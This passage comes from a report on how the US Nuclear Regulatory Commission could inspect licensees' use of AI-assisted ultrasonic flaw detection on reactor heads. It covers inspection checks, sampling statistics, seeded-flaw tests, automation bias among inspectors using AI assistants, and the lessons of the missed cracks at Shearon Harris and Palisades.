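These totals don't show how many inspectors or specialists in nondestructive examination have left, so the effect on this work is uncertain. A small specialist group could have lost much of its knowledge when two or three people retired, or it could have lost no one. The NRC also expects many more applications for new reactors, and reviewing them will take up the same experts' time. The NRC did not complete some inspections in 2025, although it attributes this to the government shutdown that began in October, not to a lack of staff.

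Congress gave the NRC three new powers in 2024, covering direct hiring, pay and bonuses. GAO found that by July 2026 the NRC had used only the bonus power, paying $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people. The NRC wanted to finish a workforce planning tool before using the other two, but has delayed the tool several times. It hardly needs the tool to hire or train a few people who understand both ultrasonics and machine learning, though it could reasonably wait for it before planning hundreds of posts.

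### Inspectors' own AI tools

With fewer staff, the NRC has a strong reason to give inspectors AI tools of their own. In January 2026, the NRC's *How We Are Using AI* listed two tools in preparation and two in use: SimplifAI, which retrieves and generates text, and Microsoft's Copilot assistants. Caroline Carusone, who became the agency's chief AI officer in June, wants to define success as inspectors spending less time on administrative work. The 2025 strategy also lists preparing for inspections, planning them and training inspectors for additional specialties as uses for AI.

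Before a visit, an inspector could ask a language model to find every document that mentions a plant's inspection software, then check whether the version in the purchase order matches the one in the qualification record. The inspector should open the documents rather than rely on the model's answer, because a language model can miss a record or invent one.

The NRC has funded research into using machine learning to inform inspection planning. But a model trained on past findings would have few or no examples of a misused flaw-finding tool, because no case has been documented at a nuclear plant. Its output might therefore direct inspectors to familiar problems and away from this one, much as a flaw-finding model can overlook an unfamiliar crack.

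The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* opposes any use of generative AI in licensing, citing its high error rates and the harm that even small mistakes could do. The argument is strongest where AI-generated text becomes part of a safety decision, and weaker for a search tool whose results an inspector checks against the source.

Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, examines whether inspectors will keep checking. Stein argues that NRC guidance on human factors helps the agency judge how licensees' staff work with automation, but not how its own reviewers do. Regulatory work is slow, which avoids the time pressure behind many automation errors. However, the slow pace also gives people months or years to get used to a tool that is usually right, lose practice at working without it, and assume that a colleague has checked.

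Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from nuclear regulation, and relies largely on evidence from medicine and aviation. In one randomised study, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Explaining the biased advice made no statistically significant difference. On these figures, an aid would still help on average if fewer than about one in five of its answers were biased in this way. But in safety work a single wrong answer can outweigh many correct ones, so an average gain is less reassuring there.

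Stein proposes five controls. An NRC inspector could apply them as follows:

| Control | How an inspector could use it |
|---|---|
| Independent verification | Read the examination log and note any concerns before asking the AI for a summary |
| Stated uncertainty and limits | Have the tool list the records it could not find or read |
| Links to evidence | Accept no finding without the document and page behind it |
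| Manual practice | Prepare some inspections without AI |
| Personal accountability and monitoring | Name the person who made each judgement, and test staff with planted errors |

Stein would reserve independent verification for conclusions that matter to safety, which keeps the workload reasonable. Planted errors are the most informative control because they test whether people catch mistakes, while a high acceptance rate could mean either that the tool is good or that nobody is checking its output. Manual practice may be the hardest control for the NRC to keep up because it takes staff time that the tools are supposed to save.

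## Inspecting a licensee's use of the tool

NRC inspectors would review an AI-assisted examination under IP 71111.08, the general procedure for in-service inspection. The NRC's *Inspection Procedures* dates the current issue to 1 May 2026, but the details below come from the previous issue, the NRC's *Inservice Inspection Activities* (2023). The two probably differ little, because the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed "no substantial change" to this procedure except fewer hours for boric acid corrosion, and the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records that the commissioners approved the staff's revisions in March. An inspector should still check the hours and wording in the 2026 issue.

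### What the NRC's procedure covers

The 2023 issue has four parts, each with its own budget of inspection hours.

| Part | When it applies | Hours per reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Nondestructive examination and welding | Every refuelling outage | 30 to 42 |
| Reactor head penetrations | Pressurised water reactors, when the licensee examines the head | 16 to 24 |
| Boric acid corrosion | Pressurised water reactors, every refuelling outage | 8 to 12 |
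| Steam generator tubes | Pressurised water reactors, when the licensee examines the tubes | 16 to 24 |

The NRC prefers inspectors to watch examinations rather than review documents afterwards. It also wants them to favour components with active cracking or special requirements, such as dissimilar metal welds. For head penetrations, the inspector reviews a sample of the ultrasonic examinations and confirms that the procedure and equipment passed a blind test. The inspector also confirms that the examination covered at least 90 per cent of the required metal in each penetration sampled.

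Neither the part on head penetrations nor the general part on nondestructive examination mentions software that marks ultrasonic data, so an improper use could pass both checks. The blind-test certificate might date from before the contractor added the tool to its procedure. The probe might have covered all the required metal while the examiner looked at only 2 per cent of the data. An inspector needs to ask whether the tool was part of the blind test and how much of the data a person read.

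The NRC's inspection guidance covers automated analysis of eddy-current data in its part on steam generator tubes. The inspector finds out whether the licensee relies on two human analyses, one human and one automatic, two automatic, or only one automatic. If possible, the inspector watches an analyst review one to five tubes. For any automatic analysis, the inspector also reviews a site-specific test of whether the system detects the plant's known and likely kinds of damage, and checks any changes the licensee made to the system because of that test. If the regional office lacks the expertise, the inspector contacts the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation at headquarters.

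These steps would also suit ultrasonic tools, and an inspector can reasonably follow them until the NRC writes something more specific. The site-specific test matters even more for a machine-learning model, because an inspector can't tell what the model will ignore by reading its internal numbers, as they could by reading the rules of an older program.

### What to ask for before the visit

The inspector should first find out whether the licensee is taking credit for the AI-assisted analysis. If the tool only checks the contractor's results, the inspector mainly needs to confirm that the contractor's examiners did not see its marks before they had finished. The rest of this section is about credited use.

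Head penetrations are the likeliest place to find a tool, since EPRI Journal (2025) describes EPRI's software for them as the first of its AI projects to reach "full field deployment". A few weeks before the outage, the inspector could ask for:

- the qualification certificate and the conditions of use
- the analysis procedure, including what each examiner has to read
- the analysis dates and the examiners' shift plan
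- the supplier's list of missed flaws and of changes to the model
- a promise to keep the raw scans, marks and logs until the inspection is closed.

The last item is easy to forget, but contractors take their computers away with them after the outage.

### The six checks

The table continues the example of the imaginary head with 80 penetrations, where the first examiner reads everything and the second reads mostly the marked areas. The licensee's own controls should have produced nearly all the records the inspector needs.

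| Check | Good answer | Bad answer | Call headquarters if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Match the job to the certificate | "It covers the 78 straight tubes. We read the 2 tapered ones without the tool." | "It's qualified for reactor heads." | The certificate is older than the tool, or its wording is ambiguous |
| 2. Confirm the version and threshold | The certificate, the computer and every report all give version 3.1 and 0.40 | "The contractor keeps it up to date." | Anyone changed the model or threshold after qualification |
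| 3. Watch an examiner and ask for the tool's limits | "It marks too little when the gain is low, so I check the gain first." | "If there was a crack, it would have marked it." | The examiner's way of working differs from the procedure and nobody can say which is right |
| 4. Compare the logs with the claimed review times | About 120 hours of first readings, all signed before anyone released the marks | 80 first readings in 20 hours | The licensee can't explain the times |
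| 5. Choose files for independent re-analysis | The new reading agrees, or the licensee explains each difference from the raw data | "The tool marked nothing there, so there's nothing to read again." | The new reading finds a possible flaw, or no independent examiner is available |
| 6. Ask for known misses | A dated list with the size and position of each flaw, and what the licensee did about it | "There aren't any." | A missed flaw resembles the cracking expected in this component |

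The order matters because some problems can be fixed only while the head is accessible. If the contractor used the wrong probe or gain, it has to scan again, so the inspector should raise this at once. It is less urgent if an examiner skipped part of a reading, because someone can still read the same file a week later.

### Matching the job, the version and the threshold

The inspector should read the plant's drawings and set-up sheets before looking at the licensee's own comparison of the planned work with the conditions of use. It is best to check first for anything unusual about the head, such as tapered tubes, old repairs, or files from a replacement probe, because a tool that suits the ordinary tubes may not suit these cases.

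If the certificate covers the contractor's ultrasonic procedure but does not name the model, the contractor may argue that the examiners are qualified and the software only helps them. That argument fails when the tool decides which data an examiner sees. The answer is less clear when the examiner reads all the data first, so a specialist at headquarters should decide those cases, preferably before the outage.

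The inspector can read the tool's version and threshold from the computer and ask the data coordinator to run the reference file. These checks show only what is installed at that moment, so the inspector should also compare the versions printed on reports from several shifts. The threshold needs its own check because someone could change it without changing the version number.

### Watching an examiner work

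In roughly two hours, the inspector could watch one first reading and five second readings of marked areas. During the first reading, the inspector should check whether the examiner goes through the whole file at a steady pace and whether the marks stay hidden until the examiner has signed. In a second reading, an examiner who dismisses a mark should give a reason based on the signal itself, not just say "It always marks there."

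Questions about specific situations work better than a general question about the tool's limits, which invites a recited answer. An inspector might ask:

- When would you not trust an empty report?
- Can you show me a file where the tool was wrong?
- What would you do if it marked nothing in a tube that you know has a repair?

An examiner who has to look up an answer in the procedure but finds it quickly is probably fine. It is more worrying if an examiner has never considered that the tool could miss something, even if every step the inspector saw was correct.

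People tend to be more careful when an inspector is watching. Observing an examiner therefore shows whether they know how to do the job, but it is weak evidence of how they work on a night shift with no inspector present. The NRC plans to keep at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant, so one of them could visit a night shift unannounced.

### Comparing the logs with the claimed times

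This is probably the most useful check for the time it takes, because an inspector can go through all 80 rows of a log in about an hour without needing to read an ultrasonic scan.

The inspector should start by comparing the total expected reading time with the hours in the shift plan. The 80 first readings should take about 120 hours. Suppose the plan has one examiner doing first readings on each of two 12-hour shifts for four days. That provides only 96 hours, even without breaks, so either the examiners had help or they didn't read everything at the expected pace.

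Individual rows can then show where the time was lost. An inspector should look for very short readings, overlapping readings by the same examiner, and first readings signed after the marks were released. Unusually short times for a group of penetrations at the end of a shift are particularly suspicious.

Short review times can have innocent explanations. Ten signatures within five minutes may mean that the examiner did the paperwork at the end of the shift, and some examiners will be faster than PNNL's estimate. It is fairer to compare the examiner's time with the same person's time on a similar head without the tool, or in the qualification test. If that person took 70 minutes then and 12 minutes with the tool, the licensee should explain the difference. A normal time is only weak evidence of proper use, so the inspector also needs to have some files read again.

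### Choosing files for re-analysis

The inspector should choose the files personally and not announce which ones until the first readings are complete. A qualified examiner who did not work on this head then reads each file in full, without seeing the marks or the earlier results. Someone from a different company, or from a laboratory such as PNNL, would be more independent than a colleague of the original examiners.

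Five files would take about seven and a half hours of that examiner's time but very little of the inspector's. A good selection might be:

- the file with the shortest first reading
- the file whose share of marked data fell furthest below its baseline
- a file in which the tool marked nothing
- the last file from a night shift
- one file chosen at random.

The new reading has to include the regions the tool left unmarked. If it covers only the marked regions, it will miss any flaw the tool missed and appear to confirm that nothing was wrong.

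The new examiner will usually find no cracks, so the harmless signals can be more informative. Suppose the procedure requires examiners to record scratches and unusual weld echoes. If the new examiner records four of these in an unmarked region where the first examiner recorded none, the first examiner may not have looked there. One extra scratch would mean little, because careful examiners often disagree about faint signals.

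### Asking about known misses

"There aren't any" could be an honest answer, especially if the tool has processed few flaws. The inspector should then ask how the licensee would know. A convincing reply would cover how many real flaws the tool has processed, who reads the unmarked data, and whether the supplier must report misses at other plants.

If the licensee has a list of the model's misses, the inspector should check that the procedure takes account of them. For instance, if the model has missed shallow cracks next to the weld, the procedure might require both examiners to read that zone in full. Inspectors should be careful not to penalise a licensee just for recording misses. A licensee that has found and dealt with three misses is usually in a better position than one that has never looked for any, and licensees would stop keeping lists if doing so automatically got them into trouble.

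### How many penetrations a random sample needs

Suppose that examiners analysed 4 of the 80 penetrations improperly, and that an inspector picks some penetrations at random for a closer look. If the inspector picks 42, then 38 remain unsampled. The chance that all four improper ones are among those 38 is:

(38 × 37 × 36 × 35) ÷ (80 × 79 × 78 × 77) = 4.7%

A sample of 42 files has a 95.3 per cent chance of including at least one of the four. A sample of 41 has a 94.8 per cent chance, so 42 is the smallest sample that gives 95 per cent confidence. The last column of the table assumes that someone reads each sampled file in full.

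| Penetrations sampled | Chance of including at least one of the four | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 7.5 hours |
| 10 | 42% | 15 hours |
| 20 | 69% | 30 hours |
| 42 | 95% | 63 hours |

Reading 42 penetrations would take about three times as long as the NRC allows for its whole inspection of a head examination. Inspectors could also fail to recognise an improper analysis in the sample. If they had a 50 per cent chance of recognising each one, the chance of catching at least one would fall from 95 to 71 per cent.

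If 5 per cent of a very large set of files are improper, each randomly chosen file has a 95 per cent chance of being proper. The chance that 59 randomly chosen files are all proper is 0.95 to the power of 59, or 4.8 per cent, so an inspector who wants at least a 95 per cent chance of finding an improper file needs to sample 59. The required sample is about the same whether the company has 10,000 files or 100,000.

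Random samples are much better at finding widespread problems than isolated ones. If examiners had analysed 20 of the 80 penetrations improperly, a random sample of 10 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A small sample can reveal a common habit, but an inspector who finds no problems in five files shouldn't conclude that all 80 were done properly.

The inspector can also check the versions, thresholds, signatures and reading times in every row of the log. Only checks that take more work, such as reading a file again, need a sample.

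### Targeted samples

An inspector can do better by looking where improper analysis is most likely. Suppose the four improper readings were rushed and are among the ten shortest in the log. An inspector who picks five of those ten at random has a 98 per cent chance of including at least one improper reading, compared with 23 per cent when picking five from the whole head.

Using a clue such as short reading time to choose files helps only if the clue points to the problem. An examiner who left each file open for 90 minutes while doing something else would not appear among the ten shortest readings. A wrong gain setting would not affect the reading time either, though it might change the share of data marked. If an inspector always uses the same clue, licensees also learn what to tidy up. This is why one of the five suggested files is chosen at random.

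A targeted sample also can't show how common a problem is. If three of the five shortest readings are improper, that doesn't mean 60 per cent of the readings for the whole head are. The licensee would have to review the rest or take a random sample to find out.

### Seeded flaws

Sampling can only find mistakes people have already made, but a seeded test can show whether they would notice a flaw. In the regulator's version, a laboratory that did not help develop the tool would add virtual flaws to copies of the plant's scans.

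The first way is to run the copies through the installed software and check whether it marks the flaws in this plant's own data. A gross failure, such as one caused by low gain or an incompatible file format, could show up immediately, and ten flaws are enough to reveal it.

The other way is to test the examiners. The laboratory removes the tool's marks from three of the seeded flaws and puts the files among those waiting for a full first or second reading. An examiner who never looks at unmarked areas will miss all three. An examiner who reads everything and finds 90 per cent of flaws has a one in a thousand chance of missing all three. A few flaws are therefore enough to show whether examiners read the data, but not to measure how well they read it.

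Seeded flaws are unlikely to reveal an occasional lapse. If an examiner skipped the unmarked areas in only 4 of 80 files, and three randomly chosen files each contained one seeded flaw, there would be about a 14 per cent chance that at least one flaw was in a file with skipped areas. The log is a better way to find such a lapse, provided the lapse left a trace in it.

The test can mislead in other ways. Examiners may recognise an artificial signal, or hear that a test is under way and read more carefully for a day. The tool may mark virtual flaws easily because its training data contained similar ones. The test also can't show that someone used the tool on the wrong material, because the seeded copy comes from the same material as the original.

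The 2023 procedure contains no such test, so an inspector would probably need the licensee's agreement and help from headquarters to run one. One person at the plant, outside the analysis team, should hold the list of seeded files and remove those files before anyone completes the official record. If this seems too risky during an outage, the laboratory could test the same examiners just after the outage, though they would be rested and would know it was a test.

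### Short outages, private models and absent contractors

Analyzing a head may take four days, and the dates can change with little warning. An inspector who misses the analysis has other options, though none lets them watch an examiner at work. The NRC lets inspectors choose an activity from a previous outage when the timing doesn't work. The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution* (2026) also provides for 7 to 9 follow-ups of selected issues a year at each site and allots 90 to 110 hours for them. That comes to about 12 hours each, which is enough to go through the logs, the version records and the list of misses. The new engineering inspection may be another option, since the NRC allows inspectors to draw on other procedures for it.

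A 20-hour on-site inspection might include 2 hours on the certificate, 1 on the version and threshold, 3 on watching and questioning examiners, 2 on the logs, 2 on choosing files and discussing the results, and 1 on known misses. The remaining 9 hours would go to the checks already in the procedure. This schedule is tight but feasible if the documents arrive before the visit.

Suppliers may refuse to reveal how their models work. This doesn't matter for most of the checks, because the inspector is judging how people used the tool and can see what it does with a reference file. However, the inspector may need the list of training data to judge whether a blind test was really blind. A supplier can mark documents containing trade secrets as confidential and ask the NRC to withhold them from the public, so secrecy isn't a reason to keep them from an inspector. If the licensee hasn't seen the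 information either, that is also a finding about its oversight of the supplier.

Contractors may also analyse the data away from the plant. For eddy-current work, the NRC allows inspectors to observe analysts at a contractor's site, in coordination with its vendor inspection branch. An inspector could do the same for ultrasonic data, or ask to watch the examiner's screen remotely. Watching remotely would be less revealing, because the inspector couldn't see whether the examiner was also working on something else.

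### What cybersecurity inspections suggest about staffing

Cybersecurity inspections, like checks on AI tools, require regional inspectors to judge unfamiliar software at a plant. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) called the NRC's cybersecurity programme "fundamentally robust" but found unclear guidance and poorly defined expectations for keeping up qualifications.

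The comparison is not encouraging, because cybersecurity inspectors have much more support.

| | Cybersecurity | AI-assisted ultrasonic analysis |
|---|---|---|
| NRC inspection procedure | A dedicated one | The general one for in-service inspection |
| Time on site | About 70 hours, shared by two inspectors | Part of about 20 hours |
| Outside experts | One contractor on each team, two before 2026 | By arrangement |
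| Special training | A qualification programme and an annual meeting | None evident for AI |

The auditors found that, even with this support, a lack of supplementary guidance on how to evaluate security controls had led to inconsistent interpretations and wasted effort. Inspectors of AI tools have no specific guidance at all, so they could easily do worse. But an inspector of a flaw-finding tool could start with six checks at a handful of plants, whereas the cybersecurity programme has to cover 147 controls at every plant.

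Experience is another constraint. At the time of the audit, the NRC's 24 qualified cybersecurity inspectors averaged about three years' experience, and eight had less than one. Each must complete at least one cybersecurity inspection every three years to stay qualified. So few plants use AI tools that many in-service inspectors might not see one in use that often. The NRC's *Table of Contents* (2026) dates the advanced training document for in-service inspectors to April 2023, two years before the first qualified use at Ringhals. Training three or four people well and having them attend every early case, in person or by video, would probably be better than giving every inspector a short course.

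Two features of the cybersecurity programme are worth copying. Its contractors advise the inspectors but cannot speak for the NRC, and a specialist from PNNL could play the same role. Headquarters also holds a meeting after each cybersecurity inspection to discuss the findings, and managers from the other regions or their representatives must attend. A similar call after each of the first ten or so AI-assisted examinations would help inspectors in different regions reach the same conclusions from the same evidence. The long information requests are less worth copying, because inspectors send three rounds, starting 120 days before the visit, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General found redundant and time-consuming tasks in the process.

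According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, recent and proposed changes will reduce baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent. Hours for in-service inspection have mostly not been cut, but the NRC's staff expect the changes to leave the regions with fewer people for work beyond the minimum, such as re-analysis and seeded tests.

When deciding what to cut, the staff also looked at how many findings each procedure produced per hour, although they acknowledged that an inspection can be valuable even if it finds nothing. If inspectors never check how licensees use AI tools, they will have no findings about them, and someone could later take the lack of findings as evidence that the checks are unnecessary. Inspectors should therefore record which checks they made, even when they found nothing wrong.

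## Responding when a flaw was missed or a tool was used wrongly

Two American plants, Shearon Harris and Palisades, show how a licensee responds to a missed flaw. In both cases, people had analysed the data without machine learning. Investigators could go back to the recorded scans and find what the examiners had missed, and they would start the same way if an AI tool had missed a flaw.

### Shearon Harris

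In spring 2012, the contractor AREVA (now Framatome) used ultrasound to examine the reactor head at Shearon Harris in North Carolina. It found cracks in four penetration tubes, which the plant repaired, but missed a crack in a fifth tube, nozzle 49, beside the weld that joins the tube to the head. The plant then ran for about a year.

The crack came to light because the licensee, Duke Energy, asked EPRI to review the 2012 recordings before the next outage. The NRC's *Shearon Harris Nuclear Plant* (2013), a special inspection report, gives the timeline:

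| Time in May 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13th, 11:00 | EPRI tells the plant about a possible flaw in nozzle 49 |
| 13th, 15:09 | AREVA estimates that it is 6.6 mm long and goes 26 per cent of the way through the wall. Duke judges the head fit for service |
| 14th, 11:00 | AREVA reports that the flaw straddles the weld |
| 15th, 12:30 | NRC staff challenge Duke's judgement because the crack may have entered the weld |
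| 15th, 17:00 | AREVA says that this is more likely than not, and that its 2012 technique was not qualified for weld metal |
| 15th, 18:49 | Duke declares the head inoperable and starts to shut down the reactor |

Four teams then separately analysed a new scan, and all confirmed the crack. It was 8 mm long and 3.9 mm deep, about a quarter of the wall thickness, and had not leaked. Two attempts to grind it out failed, so the plant repaired it by welding. The shutdown lasted more than three weeks, according to the Associated Press' *NRC to outline findings at NC's Harris nuke plant*.

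Two fully qualified examiners had reviewed the 2012 data. One had worked 24 days without a day off and the other 17, and they sat close together in a cramped, noisy space. The contractor's analysts gave inconsistent accounts of whether the two had worked independently, which neither the contract nor the ASME Code required. Duke Energy's *Licensee Event Report 2013-001-00* (2013) gives the root cause as a lack of rules on independent analysis, fatigue and distraction. That is plausible, but nobody can show that a rested examiner would have found the crack.

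It is also unclear how hard the crack was to see. Seven senior examiners told the NRC that it was visible in the 2012 data and that a qualified examiner should have found it. But Sanquist and colleagues report that, according to the root cause analysis, the crack was challenging to detect. The seven examiners already knew there was a crack, which probably made it look more obvious.

The NRC saw no wider problem with how examiners are qualified, partly because examinations under the existing rules had found "the vast majority of indications". This reasoning is weak, because nobody can count missed flaws that remain undiscovered.

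### Palisades

In November 2018, staff at Palisades in Michigan found dried boric acid on the reactor head, a sign that coolant had leaked through nozzle 25. Framatome had just examined that nozzle with ultrasound and reported no flaw. NRC inspectors asked what the scan had shown, which prompted Framatome to look again. The company found a 36 mm crack right through the wall, and later cracks in two more nozzles, according to the NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant, Unit 1—Integrated Inspection Report 05000255/2019002* (2019).

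Examiners had missed the crack in nozzle 25 in eight sets of data since 2007 (the inspection report counts seven). They had seen the signal but taken it for distortion from welding. They also compared each scan only with the one from the previous outage, about 18 months earlier, so the growth looked negligible. A comparison with data from three outages back would have made the growth obvious.

The crack at Shearon Harris began on the tube's outer surface, so Framatome trained its analysts to look for outer-surface cracks. The cracks at Palisades began on the inner surface. The NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Vendor Inspection Report of Framatome Inc* (2019) describes how this training kept the analysts' attention on the outer surface. Entergy, which owned Palisades, had never formally reviewed the lessons of Shearon Harris.

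An AI tool might have helped more at Shearon Harris, where nobody had recorded the signal, than at Palisades. Even if the tool had marked the right place every time at Palisades, the examiners could still have dismissed the mark as weld distortion.

### Deciding whether the plant can keep running

The licensee must first decide whether the component is fit for service. At Shearon Harris, the crack's position mattered more than its depth. The ASME Code allowed some cracks in the tube as deep as 75 per cent of the wall thickness, but no linear surface flaw of any size in the weld. Duke's first judgement relied on a preliminary size and the absence of a leak, and it lasted two days. A licensee should therefore treat its first judgement as provisional and write down what would change it.

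If someone used an AI tool wrongly but nobody has found a flaw, the licensee has to ask whether the examination still counts. In a close precedent at Framatome, the NRC found that the revised procedure used at Palisades in 2018 had no qualification statement of its own. Some of the changes affected how examiners analysed the data, so examinations under that revision might not have met the legal requirement. The question was still open when the inspection ended. Using an unapproved version of an AI model would raise the same question.

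The licensee should copy the outage records, the export settings and the model itself on the day the problem is discovered, before anyone installs an update or clears the computer. Without the old model, the licensee can't tell whether the tool failed to mark the flaw or the examiner dismissed the mark.

### Finding other examinations with the same error

An extent-of-condition review looks for other places where the same thing may have gone wrong. Duke, AREVA and EPRI each went through all the 2012 data after the missed flaw at Shearon Harris and found no others. The public also wanted to know whether the same examiners had made mistakes at other plants. The NRC's *Harris Special Inspection Question & Answers* (2013) said only that Duke and the contractor were looking into it.

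At Palisades, Framatome re-read the data from the other 52 relevant tubes and sent four doubtful cases to EPRI. One was acceptable, one had a crack, and two needed an eddy-current examination. Framatome argued that the mistake was unlikely at other plants because their tubes did not have the same unusual shape. The NRC accepted this argument, but shape was only one of the causes. Analysts with the same one-sided training may well have worked at other plants.

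A mistake with an AI tool can spread further than one examiner's mistake, because every plant that used the same model or setting may share it. But stored files are quick to re-run, so a licensee could often test an argument like Framatome's directly. Whether a re-run helps depends on the error:

| Error | Examinations to check | What a re-run can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | All that used it, at any plant | Nearly everything, once someone has reviewed the new marks |
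| Model misses one kind of flaw | All that used that version | Nothing with the same version, which will miss the flaw again. A person or a different model has to read the data |
| Wrong export setting | All files exported that way | Nearly everything, if the original scans still exist |
| Wrong probe, or lost contact | All scans with that set-up | Nothing. The plant has to scan again |
| Examiner skipped unmarked areas | That examiner's other work, then the team's | Little. Someone has to read those areas |

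The people who re-read the data should not work under the same conditions that caused the miss. In 2013, Duke used four teams, kept them apart until they had finished, and had them follow procedures from three organisations. When an AI tool is involved, at least one team should work without seeing the tool's marks.

### Reporting to the regulator

American plants must notify the NRC promptly of certain events and then send a written report within 60 days. These events include serious degradation of a main safety barrier, a shutdown that the plant's technical specifications require, and operation that those specifications prohibit. Duke notified the NRC about an hour after it began to shut down.

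Duke had been less careful in 2012. It told the NRC voluntarily about the four cracked tubes but sent no written report, because the cracks were within the 75 per cent limit. It had overlooked the separate rule on flaws in the weld. Entergy reported the degraded head at Palisades, but not that the plant had run with a prohibited leak. A licensee should therefore check each reporting requirement separately, even when it has already reported the event under one of them.

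If a tool was used improperly but no flaw was missed, the event may not meet any of these triggers. The licensee would still be wise to tell its NRC inspectors about it, particularly if other plants use the same tool.

### How the NRC rates a missed flaw

The NRC screens out minor issues, then rates the rest green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing safety significance. It uses a separate scale of severity levels for violations that could impede its own work, such as a failure to report.

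| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Shearon Harris, missed crack | Green, non-cited violation |
| Shearon Harris, missing report on the four cracked tubes | Severity Level IV, non-cited violation |
| Palisades, operation with a leak | Green, non-cited violation |
| Palisades, incomplete report | Minor violation, no enforcement action |
| Comanche Peak, missed flaw and tube leak | White, notice of violation |

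These ratings depend much more on what the flaw could have caused than on how poor the examination was. Palisades stayed at green partly because the leak was small and the visual examination caught it. A licensee that misuses an AI tool across a whole reactor head will therefore probably get a low-significance rating if the head turns out to be sound.

A licensee does not normally have to respond formally to a non-cited violation. The NRC issued one at Shearon Harris because the issue had very low safety significance, was neither repeated nor wilful, and was in the corrective action programme. A deliberate shortcut would not qualify, even if it did no harm. For more serious cases, the NRC can issue a notice of violation, a fine or an order. In 2003 it ordered new head examinations at pressurised water reactors.

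The NRC has since changed how it screens findings. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the NRC expects to document fewer findings of very low safety significance, or "green" findings. The missed cracks at Shearon Harris and Palisades were rated at that level. The change saves effort on small matters, but there may be fewer public accounts like these two from other plants, and these two contain far more useful detail than their green ratings suggest.

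### What Part 21 requires of suppliers

10 CFR Part 21 applies to suppliers as well as licensees. A supplier that finds a "deviation", meaning a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase documents, must evaluate whether it could create a substantial safety hazard. If it could, it is a "defect" and the supplier must report it to the NRC. A supplier that can't do this evaluation must inform its customers of the deviation so that they can evaluate it.

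Framatome told Entergy in January 2019 that the missed crack in nozzle 25 was a deviation. Framatome concluded that the deviation was not a defect, because the crack was far from a dangerous size and the head had not corroded. The NRC agreed. Entergy's procedure gave it 60 days to evaluate the deviation, but it had not done so by late June. The NRC treated the delay as a minor violation.

So a crack that went through the wall after examiners had repeatedly missed it for 11 years did not meet the definition of a defect. Part 21 probably would not require a report on most flaws that an AI tool misses either. If the purchase order sets no technical requirement for the tool, there may not even be a deviation. A contract clause on missed flaws is therefore better protection than Part 21. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists a planned rule that would amend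 Part 21, so both sides should check the current text.

### Warning other plants

The NRC can send an information notice to the whole industry. It did so in 2009 and 2011 to warn that calculations could underestimate fuel temperatures if they ignored that fuel conducts heat less well as it ages. Framatome checked its computer codes, found in 2014 that they needed more safety margin, and told its customers. A fault in a shared flaw-finding model would call for similar steps, but the five years between the first notice and Framatome's finding would be far too long.

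Warnings also have to reach someone who will act on them. Entergy had not reviewed the Shearon Harris case, or a leak at Indian Point Unit 2, another plant it owned, that happened less than six months before the one at Palisades. Part 21 reports are public, but Czeszumska notes that there are thousands of them, in a form that is hard to search. For an AI tool, the quickest way to warn plants is probably through the supplier, which could contact all of them the same day if it keeps a list of which plants use which version.

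### Four causes and their remedies

The licensee can narrow down the cause by running the stored file again with the approved model and settings. If the tool marks the flaw this time, people probably used it wrongly the first time. If it doesn't, the problem is in the model, the scan or the conditions of use.

| Cause | Typical evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tool defect | The approved version misses a flaw that it should find, in a good scan | Withdraw the version everywhere, then correct and requalify it |
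| Bad procedure | People followed the instructions and still missed the flaw | Rewrite the procedure, and requalify it if the analysis changes |
| Untrained user | The procedure was right, but the user did not know or understand a step | Train and test the user, then check that person's earlier work |
| Deliberate shortcut | The user knew the rule and broke it | Investigate, re-read all that person's work, and look for pressure from the schedule |

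Earlier cases without AI show why the distinction matters. At North Anna in Virginia, examiners missed five large flaws in a weld. Later modelling suggested their probes sent sound into the metal at 30 degrees instead of the specified 40, so retraining the examiners would not have fixed the problem. At the Ginna plant in New York, an examiner correctly followed a procedure meant for a different kind of weld, because the plant's list had the wrong material. At Point Beach in Wisconsin, NRC inspectors saw an examiner leave out some scans that an updated procedure required. The examiner was allowed to work from memory, so the better remedy may have been to keep the procedure open during the work.

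Sanquist and colleagues warn against settling on a single human error, because missed flaws usually have several causes. More training and oversight are common responses, but they often don't work. A deliberate shortcut may also have a cause beyond the individual. If only one examiner in ten skips the unmarked areas, the licensee should look at that examiner, but if eight do, it should check whether the schedule allows enough time to examine those areas.

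### A hypothetical case

The following case is invented. Plant A's tool is qualified at a threshold of 0.40. The first examiner reads everything, and the second reads only the marked areas. A year after an outage, with the reactor at full power, a data coordinator runs the tool on the old files to prepare for the next outage. The tool marks a place in penetration 31 that was unmarked in the original report, which lists a threshold of 0.55.

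**Fitness for service.** A senior examiner reads the scan and finds a crack 4 mm deep in a 16 mm wall. The licensee adds 2 mm for sizing error and 3 mm for a year's growth, to get 9 mm. Another six months' growth would bring the total to 10.5 mm, still below the limit of 12 mm, or 75 per cent of the wall. But the crack touches the weld, where no such flaw is acceptable, and the examination was not qualified for weld metal. The licensee decides to shut down, scan again and repair the tube.

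**Other plants.** The contractor used the same settings file at three other plants. The tool can process all 312 files from the four heads again at 0.40 in about five hours. This produces 130 new marks, which take about 22 hours to review at 10 minutes each. All the marks at the other three plants are harmless. Those plants keep running during the review, which is reasonable because their first examiners had read all the data. Continued operation would have been harder to justify if both examiners had seen only marked areas. If the model itself had been at fault, people would have had to read all 312 files, which would have taken 468 hours.

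**Cause.** The contractor's lead analyst had raised the threshold to reduce false calls, thinking that this affected only the display. The procedure gave the right value but didn't require anyone to check that it was used. The causes are therefore an untrained user and a weak procedure. If the lead had written in an email that approval would take too long, that would have pointed to a deliberate shortcut instead. The model worked as qualified, so the supplier has nothing to correct.

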